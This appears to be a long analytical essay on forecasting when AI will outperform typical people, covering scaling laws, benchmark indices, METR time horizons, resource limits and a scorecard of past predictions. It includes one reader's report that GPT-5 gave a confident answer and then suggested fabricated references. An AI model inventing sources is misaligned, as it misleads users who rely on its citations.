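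### Everyday abilities in professional work

Some of the failures are still relevant to a comparison with the typical person, because avoiding them takes little professional training. Astra's mistake with the token limit is the clearest case. Most adults don't know what a token is, but they have dealt with similar problems. If someone hands out 100 questionnaires and 22 come back blank, most people would check for a missing page or a dry pen before concluding that 22 people had no opinions. Astra apparently didn't make a similar check.

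This is only one mistake, and people overlook faults in their own work too. The trial doesn't show how often ordinary adults would miss this kind of error in a task they understood.

Fable is probably better than the typical person at making things like charts and websites, but it may be worse at judging them. Most adults would struggle to design a clear chart from complicated data, so Fable's crowded chart may well have been better than theirs. Many of them, though, could see that the finished chart was hard to read. The same goes for Mollick's dull course website.

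Fable did well at another ordinary skill, knowing when to ask permission. It asked Mollick before sending public-records requests to local governments on behalf of the new business.

Models seem to have become better at staying on course through a long task, at least where the rules are fixed. Mantell and Stewart describe a test on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game that takes many connected decisions to win. Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty, whereas the best models six months earlier had struggled to win at all. At the hardest difficulty it won 17%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. It won 35% at the hardest level of the sequel, a 2026 game that models know less about, so it wasn't relying only on what people had written about the original. Top players, like professional designers, are not typical people, and most people would probably lose at the hardest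 level.

These trials provide much less evidence about learning on the job. The models Epoch tested had one attempt and no feedback. The freelance index scores each project separately, so a model gets no credit for remembering what a client disliked last time. Mollick did give feedback, and Fable acted on it within minutes, but he didn't test it on a similar project a month later to see whether it would repeat the mistakes.

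An ordinary employee whose supervisor says in the first week that their charts are too crowded will usually still remember this in the sixth week. To compare how well models and typical people remember corrections, researchers could choose office jobs that most adults can learn in a few days, such as handling bookings or sorting invoices. They would give people and models the same supervisor and corrections for two months, and count how often each repeated a mistake.

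## How scaling trends bear on the date

Forecasters often try to date the prediction by extending a trend. The argument usually has four steps:

1. Companies will train each new model with more computing power, or compute.
2. More compute lowers a model's error when it predicts text.
3. Models with lower error score higher on benchmarks.
4. On some date, the scores will pass those of the typical person.

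Any step in a forecast based on scaling trends can fail even if the others hold. Companies can run short of chips, training text or money. A model's error can fall without the model gaining the ability in question, and scores can rise quickly on one benchmark and slowly on another. Many benchmarks also lack a score for the typical person, so even an accurate forecast of a model's scores on them would not show when it will outperform most people.

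### From compute to prediction error

A scaling law for compute usually has this form:

*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>

Here *L* is the model's average prediction error per token, and *C* is the compute used to train it. *E* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because some words can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name that follows "My sister's name is". The rest, *k* × *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>, is the reducible error. Researchers estimate *E*, *k* and *α* by training a series of models and fitting a curve to the results.

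If *α* is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 11%. Halving the reducible error takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, or about a million times.

The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They fitted their compute law without a floor and found that it held over a very wide range of compute. Before paying to train a much bigger model, companies could estimate how well it would predict text.

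In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that companies had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. Their formula has separate terms for the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

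DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained with about the same compute.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives an error of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. If engineers divide extra compute well between parameters and text, the reducible part falls with an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts it by about 30%. The 2020 law gave a cut of only 11%, but it applied to the whole error because that law had no floor. The 30% cut lowers Chinchilla's total error from 1.94 to 1.86, which raises the (geometric) average probability the model gives the correct next token from about 14.4% to about 15.5%.

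It is hard to tell from those two percentages what the better model can do. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multi-step arithmetic problem. If a model used to give the right answer a probability of 1% and now gives it 99%, it has learned to solve these problems. Its error on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but its average error falls by less than 0.00005, too little to notice on the curve. Memorising more song lyrics could lower the average by much more.

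Scaling laws therefore forecast a model's prediction error well but its abilities poorly. They are even less useful for models that are trained further after pre-training, because the further training rewards good answers and can make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and the apparent plateau

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers doubted that it was reliably better at coding.

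OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company charged developers 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and Altman warned that the model wouldn't top the benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, OpenAI reported scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 36.7% for GPT-4.5 and 87.3% for o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model.

Many people took Orion as a sign that progress was levelling off. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport explained this view in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* after GPT-5 came out that August. In his account, companies kept enlarging their pre-training runs after GPT-4, with diminishing gains, and then turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected post-training to produce better products,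 but not the large leaps that company leaders had promised.

He was right that companies had changed their methods. But the disappointment doesn't show that the scaling law had failed, because the law itself predicts small returns. Even if the curve holds exactly, a tenfold increase in compute removes only 11% of the reducible error, which can be poor value for hundreds of millions of dollars. The larger run did bring some improvement, since GPT-4.5 scored about four times as high as GPT-4o on the mathematics contest, but o3-mini scored much higher still and cost less.

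OpenAI trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Such models also use more test-time compute. A third source of improvement is the agent harness, which lets the model run its own code, read the error message and try again.

All three work best when something can check the answer. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten, at least one of 20 independent tries will be correct about 88% of the time, and a program that can check solutions will find it. Without that program, there is no reliable way to pick the right answer from the 20.

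Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that all four drivers of progress have kept working so far: pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding (another name for a harness). OpenAI, for example, credits GPT-6 Astra partly to work on pre-training. So the 2024 slowdown was real for one method, but Newport's expectation of modest improvements was wrong for mathematics and programming.

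### Evidence that progress sped up

The change of methods shows up in the data as a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point and compared its forecast for the next six months with what happened. Then they added the next data point and repeated the test. A curve that fits old data only because it is flexible tends to do badly on this test.

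On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress will continue at the new rate or keep speeding up.

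WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that set-up. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up aren't independent evidence, because all of them draw heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This matters for a claim about people in general, because few everyday tasks have answers that are easy to check.

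### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy for those of 2026, and every older model would have scored zero on the newest ones. The ECI avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. If several models took both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second test is. Epoch can then compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard one.

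*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. Its basic assumption is that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability unless the test is much too hard for it or much too easy. An S-shaped curve has this property:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

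The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks with a difficulty of 155. Capability rises by the same five points in every row.

| Capability | Gentle curve (*a* = 0.25) | Steep curve (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 140 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 145 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 22% | 8% |
| 155 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 78% | 92% |
| 165 | 92% | 99% |
| 170 | 98% | 100% |

The score on the steep benchmark would barely change while capability rose from 135 to 145. It would then jump from 8% to 92% over the ten points after 150, and the benchmark would stop being useful. The jump would happen because the models had reached the level of difficulty at which the test can measure progress, not because they had started improving faster.

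On an S-shaped curve, each equal gain in capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. A score of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one right answer for every four wrong ones. Rising from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does rising from 10% to 20%, but rising from 10% to 12% increases them by only about a fifth. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated this when he made his early forecasts, and it is one reason they underestimated the pace of progress.

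Two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, set the scale of the index. On this scale GPT-6 Astra scores 166, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a record 170 on mathematics alone, according to Lee. Those figures predate the November releases of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Small gaps between models are hard to interpret without margins of error. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that a newer statistical method gives the index better-justified margins.

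Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 16 points higher. At that pace, models would take about 16 months to go from 8% to 92% on the gentle benchmark in the table, and about eight months on the steep one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) cannot place a model above or below people because it has no human reference point. An ECI value of 100 is 30 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and, unlike an IQ of 100, does not represent the human average. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page explains that a value is abstract until the curve for a particular benchmark converts it into an expected score.

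Adding people to the scale wouldn't be simple, because the index assumes that a test that is harder for one test taker is harder for all of them, which isn't true of people and models. Nearly every recent model would be far ahead of the typical person if Epoch placed that person using PhD-level science questions, but the best models would be behind if it used questions about ordinary scenes. A line through the models' scores would then cross the human level on two different dates, perhaps years apart, and the index gives no way to tell which one matters.

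### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time-horizon measure is based on human performance, which is probably why forecasters quote it so often. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model itself may finish much sooner.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed as the task's length. Each model tries every task, normally six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

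Requiring a higher success rate makes a model's horizon much shorter. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and its odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. Its horizon is then 6.75 hours at 80%, three hours at 90% and 16 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

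A model may always succeed at some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and always fail at others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to early 2025, the best models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. An update that January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6,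 with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now labels horizons above 16 hours on those tasks as unreliable.

METR brought in harder tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Changing the tasks was necessary, but it makes the 27-hour figure harder to compare with earlier ones, because METR had already found that its trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

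ErnestScribbler's independent *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) suggests that METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizons. The check allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the check, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well.

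### Extending the trend by a year

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 12 / 3.6 = 3.33 times in a year and grows by a factor of 2<sup>3.33</sup>, or about ten. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and shows how the horizon in November 2027 depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 272 hours | 7 |
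| Doubling every seven months, as before | 89 hours | 2 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, but today's figure is 2.3 times too high | 118 hours | 3 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, but today's figure is 2.3 times too low | 626 hours | 16 |

If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date shifts by only about four months at the current pace. A return to the old doubling time would matter more, because the 272-hour horizon would then arrive after 23 months instead of 12.

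A year from now, the best public model may be able to do about half of the well-defined programming projects that take a skilled professional several weeks. Models passed most adults on these tasks long ago, so this forecast doesn't show when they will overtake the typical person, who can't do such projects at all. The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

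METR also doesn't give the horizon of an ordinary adult on the same tasks, so a horizon of 272 hours wouldn't by itself show that a model had outperformed anyone. The length of a task can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A model that can do a day's programming may still fail a task that takes an adult five seconds, such as judging whether two more books will fit on a shelf.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for treating the chart as a forecast for all knowledge work, although it covers software tasks. METR makes a similar point. Using less reliable data, it found similar exponential growth in other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

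Such differences can delay a date by years. If models' horizon in some area is 100 times shorter than in software and also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach today's software level in about two years. If it doubles every seven months, this will take nearly four years. Some abilities may not follow an exponential trend.

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work because they come with full instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically.

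Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes the charts badly misleading. He compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google had published on the use of AI in their own research. For the same models, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimate for the best model in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that the companies' own horizons were about 12 and nine minutes. OpenAI's horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than the charts suggest.

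Naam estimated his long horizons by converting ECI values rather than using METR measurements, and the results are sensitive to the conversion. An 80% success rate is also a severe test for real work if some tasks are impossible, an objection he discusses. If a quarter of the requests lacked information that nobody could supply, even a perfect worker would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. His comparison still gives good reason to doubt that "27 hours" describes what a model can do in an office. It is weaker evidence about how models compare with the typical adult, who would also do badly at OpenAI's research tasks.

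### Checkable tasks, pictures and judgement

Scores on checkable tasks have risen very fast. Todd reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The table compares this gain with those on two other tests, using odds because percentage points understate gains near the top of the scale.

| Test | Change in score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
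| FrontierMath, best model, nine months | 40% to 94% | 23 |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 7.8% to 62.7% | 20 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 | 23.5% to 44.6% | 2.6 |

People scored 93.1% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what pictures and videos imply. Their odds of answering correctly were about 13.5 to 1, nearly 17 times those of Opus 5.5. The Opus models improved from 23.5% to 44.6% in two releases, so their odds rose by an average factor of about 1.6 per release. At that rate, Anthropic would need about six more releases to match the people who took the test.

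That calculation is not a reliable forecast, because two steps are too few to establish a trend, the time between releases varies, and the S-shaped curve for this test may be steeper or gentler than the others. It does show how much the date depends on the choice of test. If the odds on Humanity's Sixth Sense rose as fast as they did on FrontierMath, scores would rise from GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% to the human level in about seven months.

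Reliability has improved more modestly. On Humanity's First Exam, the odds of answering an easy question correctly on a single try rose about 1.5-fold from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November. METR's 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as its 50% horizon, which suggests that models are becoming more reliable on software tasks of a given length. Neither result includes a human baseline.

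Judgement is even harder to plot on a trend line. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update included some tasks without a checkable answer. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

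These tasks show where models are weak, but they don't give a date, because one round of results can't show how fast models are improving. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Companies' launch announcements add little information about the trend. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of professional work. The results for that test therefore end with an earlier model.

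### What could bend the trend

Reinforcement learning grew quickly, partly because it started small. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning one year and 50% the next. That is a 50-fold increase without building a data centre. The company can't repeat it, since moving from 50% to 100% would only double the amount. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute, and some of the speed-up since 2024 may fade.

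Total compute has physical limits. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips, so ten times the compute on the same hardware in the same time would take over a million. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a million of them would use 1.4 gigawatts, which is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Better chips and more efficient training methods reduce the number of chips needed, but companies also need chips to serve their customers. Models that reason for longer increase that demand, using hardware that could otherwise be used for training.

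The supply of text also limits pre-training. Under the 2022 scaling law, a company that uses ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as much text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Three tenfold increases in compute would raise this to about 47 trillion, then 150 trillion, then 470 trillion. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that usable public text written by people totals about 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty.

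Companies can partly make up for a shortage of human text by having models generate their own practice material. In mathematics and programming, a program can throw away the wrong answers, so the supply is almost unlimited. Reliable practice material is much harder to produce for social skills, such as noticing that a guest wants to go home. The shortage could therefore widen the gap between the abilities that are already far ahead and those that are behind.

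Money may run short before chips or text. If training compute grew fourfold each year while the price of a calculation fell by 30%, the cost of the largest run would multiply by 2.8 each year, going from $1 billion to about $170 billion in five years. Revenue has grown fast enough to support much larger runs. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. But they also have to pay for running the models, and investors will cover the gap between revenue and spending only as long as they expect a return.

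AI could instead speed up progress by doing more of the research. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to three times), according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

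Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also measured the speed-up largely with the ECI, so its estimate shares the index's emphasis on mathematics and programming. If AI researchers mainly make models better at work that a computer can check, they could double the pace of progress without bringing forward the date when a model understands an ordinary scene as well as most adults do.

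## How past forecasts turned out and what forecasters expect now

Forecasters have made two opposite mistakes about AI. Company leaders have named dates by which AI would surpass people overall, and those dates have passed or been pushed back. Most other forecasters expected AI to improve on fixed tests far more slowly than it did.

### Dates for surpassing people

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He thought so because he believed the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold every nine months. His guess required an AI system to outperform the best living person at any mental task by the end of 2025. AI fell far short of that. In October 2025 the best AI agent matched paid professionals on 2.5% of freelance projects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast,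 graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of well-known predictions, also counts the guess as missed.

On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus, who quotes both statements, thinks Musk repeated the old prediction with a later date. The new version is easier to test, though, because it leaves out physical work and covers every digital task. It will be wrong if some person still beats the best AI at even one digital task at the end of 2027.

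Three weeks later Musk dropped the exception for physical work and forecast that AI would surpass people in "all fields", which, read literally, includes plumbing and nursing. He was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles and had reposted his own 2021 forecast that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative and expected AI to surpass people by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*).

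Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars in 2024 and in 2026, and Musk answered neither offer. His silence is weak evidence that he doubts his own forecasts, since people ignore bets for many reasons. A bet would have been useful mainly because the two men would have had to agree on what "smarter" means.

Amodei's forecast that AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027 is nearly due. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, links to a January 2025 news report of the forecast. "By 2027" could mean the first or the last day of that year, and "people" could mean typical adults or experts. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of professionals on most freelance projects, so Amodei will almost certainly miss if he meant experts and the first day. He has a much better chance if he meant typical adults and the last day.

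According to Newport, Amodei told a television interviewer in May 2025 that AI was "starting to get better than humans at almost all intellectual tasks". That claim would be hard to refute, because "starting" could describe a process that takes years. Amodei also said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Economists can use official statistics to settle that forecast by 2030 if they can separate the effect of AI from other causes.

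Altman's prediction in Berlin that he would not be smarter than GPT-5 had a clear deadline, the model's release, but no test. He could have tested it by attempting the same exams and practical tasks as GPT-5. He also forecast that by 2030 models would do things people cannot. The Navier–Stokes proof arguably fulfilled that forecast four years early, since mathematicians had tried to settle the problem for decades.

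| Forecast | Deadline | What would make it true | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | End of 2025 | AI outperforms the best person at any mental task | Missed |
| Musk, August 2026 | End of 2027 | AI outperforms the best person at every digital task | Open |
| Musk, September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 | AI outperforms people in every field | Open |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 2027 | AI outperforms people, of an unstated kind, at almost everything | Open |
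| Altman, February 2025 | Release of GPT-5 | GPT-5 outscores Altman on agreed tests | Nobody ran the tests |
| Altman, September 2025 | 2030 | AI does something that people cannot | Arguably met |

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI raised expectations further when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Marcus (2025) says in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that Altman claimed the model could do anything a PhD student could.

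Many users were disappointed with GPT-5, and within days more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport thought it seemed "just fine", since it was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others.

GPT-5's score of 57 out of 100 on the ten abilities of a well-educated adult is a better measure of how it compares with people than this reception is. The reception shows only that GPT-5 fell short of what people had expected from OpenAI, and those who like GPT-4o's manner might well choose it over a cleverer model.

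One of Newport's readers, a specialist with a PhD, tried GPT-5's reasoning mode on a puzzle from work. The model gave a confident answer, apologised when the reader objected, and then suggested some references. The reader knew the references were fake because they named the scholar who had posed the puzzle. The reader was still sure that the model was "better than me at most" tasks, but wasn't ready to trust it. Supporters and sceptics of Altman's prediction could both cite this judgement.

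### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader could have done well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

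The table shows some of the forecasts Todd checked. Many come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
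| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
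| Annual revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked on track. His revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for all frontier AI companies at the end of 2026. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the other two underestimated the pace of progress.

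The largest company's revenue exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios. Overall, though, events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in that scenario, according to Todd. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Some forecasts were outdated within weeks. In the LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

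One group came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, but the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. These forecasters also underestimated progress, but they gave a fair idea of what the next year would bring.

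The contrast on FrontierMath is odd because Todd expected only 32% a year later, even though he was more bullish than most of his panel. The survey Epoch AI describes took into account a 24% score OpenAI had announced for o3, so its participants may have started from a higher number. Either way, the claim that forecasters underestimated progress is truer of some groups than of others.

### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

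The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

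The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

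A forecast for 2040 implies something about each year before it. If the chance is the same every year until the event happens, 60% over 15 years works out at

1 − 0.4<sup>1/15</sup>

or about 6% a year. On the same assumption, 81% implies about 10% a year and 30% implies about 2%. The proof came within roughly a year of the survey, so even the experts in the optimistic quarter would have called it unlikely that soon. Events with a 6% chance do happen, and one surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless. It is more worrying that so many of the misses were in the same direction.

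Todd had given a solution to a Millennium Prize problem only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", so his record also includes a large miss.

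The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A grades on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. In March 2023 GPT-4 took a newer midterm and got an A, with 73 points out of 100. That didn't settle the bet, but with almost six years left before the deadline, it made Caplan very likely to lose.

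Caplan's forecast was precise enough to be shown wrong quickly. He named the exams, the grade and the date, and he marked the answers himself, so he could not easily explain away the A. The comparison is also with students who have taken the course. Most adults have never taken it and would probably fail the exams.

### Why both records can be right

AI can pass the typical person on most abilities earlier than forecasters expect, yet take longer than they expect to be ahead on every one. Suppose they expect AI to pass the typical person on each of five abilities in 2028, and it does so on one in 2025, two in 2026, one in 2027 and the last in 2031. Four of the five forecasts were too late, and the average date, 2027, is a year earlier than forecast. But a forecast that AI would be ahead on all five in 2028 was three years too early, because that date depends only on the last ability.

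Surveys of researchers show how hard it is to predict the order in which AI will master different tasks. In a large 2023 survey, the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the survey a year later, the forecast for solving a famous mathematics problem was 2054. The dates are only roughly comparable because different people answered the two surveys. Still, AI has solved the famous problems while remaining far behind people at working out what an ordinary picture implies.

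The wording of a survey question also changes the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The two questions are similar enough that a gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

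A clear test helps only if it measures what the forecaster meant. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, partly because the US had 36,024 radiologists in 2023, up from 30,723 in 2014. But Hinton based his advice on how well software would read scans, and the number of radiologists is a poor measure of that. A hospital can employ more radiologists because it orders more scans, or because someone has to take legal responsibility for the results.

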